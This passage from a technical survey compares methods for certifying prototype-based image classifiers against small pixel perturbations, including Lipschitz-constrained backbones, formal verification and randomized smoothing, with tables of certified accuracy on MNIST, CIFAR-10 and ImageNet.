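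The norms also differ. The study applies the theorem to ℓ2 changes, while the 53% result is for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.20. On MNIST, these can have an ℓ2 size of up to 0.20 × 28 = 5.6. Since an average ℓ2 change of 2.93 was enough to fool Lipschitz-GLVQ, even a perfect ℓ2 certificate would guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.1 on average.

### Layers that never magnify a change

A proof is possible if developers build the backbone from layers with known Lipschitz constants. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

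For ordinary networks, this product is usually far too large to be useful. Ten layers, each with a constant of 1.5, give a product of about 58. The true constant may be much smaller, because different layers may magnify different changes. Suppose one layer doubles the first pixel and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they leave the image unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) notes.

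The usual solution is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product is at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- **Regularization** adds the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Running the correction to the end after every update would take too long, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal and the limit isn't strict.
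- **Parameterization** learns unrestricted numbers θ and uses a formula to turn them into a permitted matrix. For instance, exp(θ − θᵀ) is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training learns the angle. With most of these methods, developers can compute the matrix once after training, so predictions take no longer than usual.
- **Manifold optimization** starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes the training step so that every update leads to another orthogonal matrix.

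Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal, because the constraint applies to the matrix that describes a small filter's effect on the whole image. Some methods apply the constraint separately to each frequency of the image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, avoids learned filters and alternates between shifting the features sideways and mixing them with orthogonal matrices. *Orthogonium* (2026) provides a library of ready-made orthogonal layers.

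Standard attention layers, the core of vision transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the weights they apply to an input depend on that input. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Prototype classifiers built on vision transformers, such as ProtoViT, would need either a different kind of backbone or a different proof.

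A 1-Lipschitz backbone can still produce certificates close to zero if training ignores the margin. For a prototype head, developers could use the 2020 loss that enlarges each image's margin up to ε, with distances measured between features. With L = 1, ε is the size of the pixel change the model should withstand. Training for a larger margin tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, so *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) trains two versions of its network for each task, one for accuracy and one for robustness. The perceptual distance LipSim was similarly less accurate on unaltered images than the unconstrained DreamSim.

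This approach keeps the prototype explanation intact because the model still compares features with prototypes in a single pass, and projection onto training patches works as before. The explanation also becomes harder to manipulate, because an image change of size s can change the distance between any patch and any prototype by at most s. If a bird's head is the closest patch to a prototype by more than 2s, no change of size s can move the match to the stomach. But the matching regions may still not look alike to a person.

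### Bounds computed for a finished model

Formal verification works on a model that is already trained. A verifier describes the network and all permitted changes to the image as a set of mathematical constraints, then checks whether any permitted change can alter the class. Brau and colleagues explain that deciding this exactly is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks. Faster verifiers enclose all the features an attacker could reach in a larger but simpler region. If the whole region lies on the correct side of every decision boundary, the class can't change.

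A nearest prototype head with ℓ2 distances adds little difficulty to verification. To show that features z stay closer to w⁺ than to w⁻, the verifier has to bound 2z · (w⁻ − w⁺), a weighted sum of the features. Verifiers for ordinary networks already bound differences between class scores in the same way. The certified radius can be larger than r/L, because r/L covers the worst case, in which the attacker can move the features straight towards the boundary at the maximum rate.

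Another option is to compute a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Semidefinite programs, which are convex optimisation problems with matrices as unknowns, can give accurate bounds on this constant but become too large for big networks. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) replace the one large problem with smaller constraints for each layer. They report much better Lipschitz bounds and running times on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with competitive accuracy.

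Verifying a finished model doesn't change its accuracy, prototypes or robustness. The ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues attacked had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so their certified accuracy at that perturbation size is also zero with any verifier. Useful certificates would require a more robust model, and training for robustness usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Smoothing the whole model with noise

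Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including a prototype network with an unconstrained backbone. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the ℓ2 certificate is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this gives 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied the method to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence had managed at the time.

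Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the lower estimate of p isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. Accuracy depends on how well the model classifies noisy images, so *Robust and Accurate* (2022) stresses that the original model needs special training. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) identifies this as a limit on the radii that plain smoothing can certify for large images. The loss of detail could be a serious problem when classifying bird species that differ only in small markings.

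Smoothing also weakens the prototype explanation. The decision is a vote over perhaps thousands of noisy copies of the image, and each copy may match different prototypes. A display could show how often each prototype was the best match, but the certificate covers only the winning class.

### Smoothing the features

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) averages features instead of votes, which preserves the comparison with prototypes. The method is for few-shot learning, where a model must recognise new classes from one or a few labelled examples. Each class's prototype is the average of its examples' features.

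Let f be a backbone whose features always have length 1, and let g(x) be the average of f(x + noise) over all possible Gaussian noise. However irregular f is, g has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L = √(2/π)/σ.

To see why, let v be any direction of length 1 in pixel space:

1. The rate at which g changes in direction v is the average of f(x + noise) × (noise · v), divided by σ².
2. Since f has length 1, the length of this average is at most the average of |noise · v|.
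3. The product noise · v is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so the average of its absolute value is σ√(2/π).
4. Dividing by σ² gives √(2/π)/σ.

The composition result then applies with this L and the distance from g(x) to the boundary. Suppose σ = 1, which makes L about 0.80. If the smoothed features are 0.6 and 0.8 away from two prototypes that are 0.7 apart, the distance to the boundary is (0.64 − 0.36)/(2 × 0.7) = 0.2, and the pixel certificate is about 0.2/0.80 = 0.25.

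Pautov and colleagues print this formula with the squared distance between the prototypes in the denominator. Their derivation gives the unsquared distance, as does the formula from Voráček and Hein. In the example, the printed formula would give a certificate of 0.36, which is too large. Their algorithm also contains the squared distance, so if their code does too, the reported certificates are too large whenever two prototypes are less than 1 apart.

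The method cannot average over all possible noise, so it estimates the distances from samples. The squared distance from a sample average to a prototype is too large on average, because the remaining noise adds to it. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by computing two independent averages, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the dot product of the results. The expected value of this dot product is exactly the squared distance they need.

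Tests of the method used new classes from CUB-200 and two other photograph collections, with five classes to choose from in each task. Certifying a bird photograph took about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The procedure failed to determine the closest prototype for 1.2% to 3.8% of images, depending on the dataset and the required confidence. Training on noisy images improved both robustness and accuracy on unattacked images.

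Averaging features preserves the explanation better than taking a vote, because the decision still depends on distances to prototypes. With a single example per class, each prototype is the feature vector of a real image. But the model compares it with the average feature vector of many noisy copies of the test image, so no single copy accounts for the distance.

### Attempts on prototype networks

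*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* combined a 1-Lipschitz backbone with a nearest-neighbour head as early as 2019. Its certificate is the hypothesis margin, measured between features. Replacing the training examples with learned prototypes would give a certified deep prototype classifier without changing the proof.

Searches of arXiv found no deep prototype image classifier from 2025 or 2026 with a certificate in pixel space. Khan and colleagues came closest, but their limit on the backbone is unproven. Soria and colleagues' explanations guarantee a class for all images whose features meet certain conditions, but they don't bound how far the pixels can change before those conditions fail. Outside image classification, *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) proves the same kind of composition result for a system that assigns company data to prototypes,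 but also assumes the network's Lipschitz constant.

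## How do these guarantees compare with those for other classifiers?

The prototype classifiers with proven guarantees against pixel changes all compare raw pixels. In a 2022 comparison on MNIST, one of them had the highest deterministic certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of 1.58. Neural networks do better on MNIST for ℓ∞ changes, and much better on photographs. A fair comparison uses the same dataset, norm and perturbation size, and separates deterministic guarantees from probabilistic ones, which have a small chance of being wrong.

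### ℓ2 changes on MNIST

Voráček and Hein compared PNPC, which they trained on its own robustness bound, with five deterministic methods for neural networks. Four of these (GloRob, LocLip, BCP and orthogonal convolutions) limit the network's Lipschitz constant. The fifth, CAP, computes a convex region that contains every output an attacker could produce. The table also includes two networks certified by randomized smoothing. The row for STN, another form of smoothing, comes from the 2020 comparison by Saralajew and colleagues. A dash means the comparison gives no figure.

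| Classifier | Guarantee | Unaltered images | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 1.58 | Certified, 2 | Under attack, 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | deterministic | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% | 73.0% |
| GloRob | deterministic | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – | 81.9% |
| Orthogonal convolutions | deterministic | 98.1% | – | 61.0% | – | 75.5% |
| LocLip | deterministic | 96.3% | – | 55.8% | – | 78.2% |
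| BCP | deterministic | 92.4% | – | 47.9% | – | 64.7% |
| CAP | deterministic | 88.1% | – | 44.5% | – | 67.9% |
| STN | probabilistic | 98.9% | – | 69.0% | – | about 90% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | probabilistic | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | probabilistic | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% | – |

PNPC's certified accuracy is ten percentage points higher than that of GloRob, the best of the deterministic networks. But three of those networks kept more accuracy under attack than PNPC, so they may be more robust. PNPC's lead is in how much robustness can be proven, since its certified accuracy is exact, while the networks' is 14 to 23 points below their accuracy under attack.

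Voráček and Hein trained the network with orthogonal convolutions themselves. They tried 20 settings and reported the best result from any point in training, which favours the network. However, they padded the digits to fit an architecture designed for larger images, which they say was probably not the best way to adapt it.

With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies more images than PNPC at 1.5. It certifies none at 2 because the number of noisy copies, N, limits the size of the certificate. Even if all N copies get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is only α^(1/N), where α is the accepted chance of error. With the common settings N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the largest possible certificate is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Doubling σ to 1 doubles this limit but makes the digits harder to recognise, and PNPC has higher accuracy than the σ = 1 network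 in every column.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong if the software that computes them has errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the method listed above as GloRob. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust within a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

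Brau and colleagues raise the more general concern that a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. Stopping the estimation early gives a constant that is too small and certificates that are too large. None of this shows that the 62.8% in the table is wrong. PNPC's formula doesn't need such an estimate, although rounding errors can affect it too.

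### Why networks lead in ℓ∞

For ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 on MNIST, the order is different. The prototype classifiers in this table measure ℓ∞ distances between pixels.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of ℓ∞ distances | 98.6% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.2% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Robust boosted trees | 97.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GLVQ | 96.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
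| Network with ReLU stability training | 97.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| PNPC | 94.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% |

This is partly because proofs for networks work better in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ limit gives every pixel its own range of permitted values, and methods such as CROWN-IBP pass these ranges through the network layer by layer. An ℓ2 limit of 1.58 doesn't give useful ranges, because it lets an attacker change any single pixel from black to white. For the two best networks in the table, certified accuracy is only one or two points below accuracy under attack, so prototypes gain little advantage from having exact or nearly exact proofs.

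The networks are also actually more robust here. Attacks reduced GLVQ's accuracy to 81.0%, while the best networks have a proven accuracy of about 93%. This is probably because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can't turn a nearly black pixel into a white one. A network can learn something close to this rounding in its first layers, and a decision tree does something similar when it tests a pixel against a threshold, but a prototype classifier that compares raw pixels has no such step. Rounding helps less in ℓ2, where an attacker with a limit of 1.58 can push nine black pixels past the halfway point.

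The top row suggests that the ℓ∞ distance is not the problem. Each neuron in that row's network computes the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and a learned vector, much as a prototype-based classifier compares an image with a prototype. The network stacks several layers of these comparisons and reached 93.1%, compared with 80.8% for GLVQ's single layer.

### Guarantees in three norms at once

PNPC's combined guarantee for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes covers 85.8% of the MNIST test digits. Voráček and Hein compared it with MMR-Univ, a network that Croce and Hein trained specifically for guarantees in several norms. MMR-Univ's certified accuracy at the same limits was 79.2%.

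The network was weakest in ℓ1, where its proof certified 79.2% of images although 93.6% withstood attacks. In ℓ∞ it did slightly better than PNPC, 87.6% to 85.8%. Its true accuracy against all three kinds of change lies between 79.2% and 87.6%, so it could be higher than PNPC's. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, the network certified 35.4% of images, GLVQ 35.2% and PNPC 32.7%.

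### Tree ensembles on small tables of data

Prototype classifiers compare well with tree ensembles when each input is a short list of measurements. Saralajew and colleagues tested GLVQ on three such datasets against robust ensembles of decision trees and of stumps (trees with a single test). The table compares GLVQ with the best ensemble for each dataset, using ℓ∞ limits.

| Dataset | Limit | GLVQ, unaltered | GLVQ, certified | Best ensemble, certified |
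|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.4% (trees) |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 74.7% | 68.2% | 69.5% (stumps) |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 92.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% (trees) |

The first two test sets are so small that the differences amount to one patient out of 137 on breast cancer and two out of 154 on diabetes. Saralajew and colleagues also trained each GLVQ model several times and kept the one with the best certified result, which may make GLVQ look slightly better than it is. Still, GLVQ achieved these results with at most eight prototypes per class. The datasets have only eight to ten features, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifiers would compare on images.

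### Photographs

The next table compares older methods and the best recent 1-Lipschitz networks, which never magnify a change to the image, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 size of 36/255. The last column shows how many times each method runs its model to certify one image. The two smoothing rows (STN and randomized smoothing) give probabilistic guarantees.

| Classifier | Year | Unaltered images | Certified | Runs per image |
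|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, hypothesis margin | 2020 | 48.6% | 38.1% | 1 |
| GLVQ, exact radius | 2022 | 48.6% | 41.5% | – |
| PNPC, exact radius | 2022 | 49.2% | 41.9% | – |
| GTLVQ | 2020 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 1 |
| CAP | 2018 | 61.2% | 52.0% | at least 3,073 |
| STN | 2019 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 100 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2019 | about 82% | about 73% | 100,100 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 1 |
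| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 1 |

Even with the exact radius, GLVQ's results were far below those of the networks of the time. Among the deterministic networks in the 2022 comparison, LocLip certified 60.7% and GloRob 58.4%. By 2026, the best result for a 1-Lipschitz network was almost twice PNPC's.

Low clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of this gap. PNPC certifies 85% of the images it classifies correctly, and LipNeXt without synthetic data certifies 86%. At somewhat larger perturbations, GLVQ certifies a higher share of its correct decisions (78% at 0.25) than this version of LipNeXt (69% at 72/255, or about 0.28). Pixel prototypes classify only half of the photographs correctly, but those correct decisions are about as stable as a modern certified network's.

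Prototype classifiers looked more competitive in ℓ∞ at 8/255, mainly because every method did badly. In the 2020 comparison, GLVQ certified 20.4% of CIFAR-10 images, CAP 21.8%, robust trees 25.3% and the best network 32.0%. At 2/255, GLVQ certified only 34.5%, compared with 53.9% for CAP.

Adversarially trained networks with no proof of robustness also far outperform prototype methods. Brau and colleagues cite one that reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images. The prototype network Adv-DPNP reached 49.2%, but it used a much smaller training set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its prototypes.

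### The cost of a certificate

In 2020, speed was the strongest argument for prototypes. GLVQ's certificate requires almost no computation beyond the classification itself, whereas randomized smoothing used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose a class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. Saralajew and colleagues report that this took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so 10,000 test images would take about 42 hours. GLVQ certified all of them in the time smoothing took for one. The exact method for prototypes is between the two in speed, taking about a quarter of a second per CIFAR-10 image for ℓ2 changes.

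Prototype classifiers no longer have this advantage, because 1-Lipschitz networks also certify an image in a single run. A large network still needs far more computation per run than a small prototype classifier. The GLVQ model has 3.9 million parameters, while the LipNeXt model with 81.7% certified accuracy has 512 million.

Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of an image per certificate. For ImageNet photographs, each copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 305 million. The method allows a 0.1% chance of error per image, so about ten certificates could be false in a test set of 10,000 images.

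The computation required also limits how precisely researchers can measure the results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) ran certification on only 250 ImageNet validation images. If about half pass, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, enough to hide a modest difference between two methods.

### ImageNet and the current position of prototypes

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, *LipNeXt* reports a model with 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 36/255 and 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. A second model, trained for larger changes, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a size of 1 and 41.0% on unaltered images. Both models have two billion parameters, and accuracy was still rising with model size. The best earlier Lipschitz networks in the same comparison reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the smaller size, using synthetic images, and 14.2%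 at the larger one.

Smoothing can start from a much more accurate classifier. The ImageNet classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* gets 88.6% of ordinary validation images right, although noise lowers the accuracy of the smoothed version. Most recent smoothing methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, so the classifier receives something close to a normal photograph.

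However, the denoiser can misjudge the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that caused the most damage and trained the classifier on the results. They report the highest certified accuracies for ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. PNPC's 2022 MNIST results are therefore a historical baseline for smoothing as well. LipNeXt's experiments don't include MNIST, so they don't show whether current deterministic networks have overtaken PNPC there.

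Neither PNPC nor GLVQ has pixel certificates on ImageNet. The obvious way to get them is to put a prototype head on a 1-Lipschitz backbone. With one prototype per class and ℓ2 distances, such a head is a linear classifier, so LipNeXt's figures are a reasonable first guess at what it could achieve. An actual model might do worse, especially if its prototypes also had to stay close to real images.

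### Patches, rotations and altered training data

All these figures are for changes that are small in some norm, but many realistic attacks make larger changes. Turning a single CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73, about 12 times the usual limit of 36/255. On MNIST, a certificate of 1.58 covers any change to two pixels but not to three, so it doesn't protect against a sticker-like patch. Moving a 20-pixel vertical pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes about 40 pixels and has an ℓ2 size of about 6.3. Saralajew and colleagues trained their models on slightly shifted and rotated images, which may help in practice, but their certificates don't cover such changes.

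Voráček and Hein acknowledge that norm limits are only a stand-in for the real aim, which is to give images with the same content the same class. Checking that directly would require a person to judge every altered image. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits as a minimum test, which is still reasonable because an attacker who can add a patch can usually also make small changes to other pixels. But passing a minimum test is weak evidence of safety. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly across a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one step on the 8-bit scale.

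A norm guarantee can be stricter than necessary for accidental damage. Brau and colleagues note that small adversarial changes rarely occur by chance, so a camera with a noisy sensor may work well without a certificate.

A developer can also combine small certificates into a guarantee against a larger change if that change has only one or two adjustable settings. Suppose an attacker may brighten every pixel of an MNIST digit by the same amount, up to 0.2, which is an ℓ2 change of up to 5.6. The developer can compute certificates for 11 versions of the digit, brightened by 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.2. Every other permitted version is within 0.28 of one of these, so if all 11 have the same predicted class and certificates above 0.28, no permitted brightening can change the class. The same approach works for rotations, given a bound on how far the pixels change between neighbouring angles.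 It does not work for patches, because they have too many possible contents. The method needs many certificates per image, so it suits classifiers that produce each one in a single run.

A certificate takes the trained model as given, so it doesn't protect against altered training data. If someone has planted a backdoor like those in the medical PIP-Nets, the certificate for a clean image can be valid even though adding the trigger moves the image outside the certified radius. The hypothesis margin could help, because it is a distance the prototypes can move without changing the decision. A proof that altering a given number of training images moves every prototype by less than that margin would guarantee the decision against attacks that alter that many images. The margin theorems don't supply such a proof, and it would be hard to obtain for gradient-based training, where changing a few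 examples can lead to quite different prototypes.
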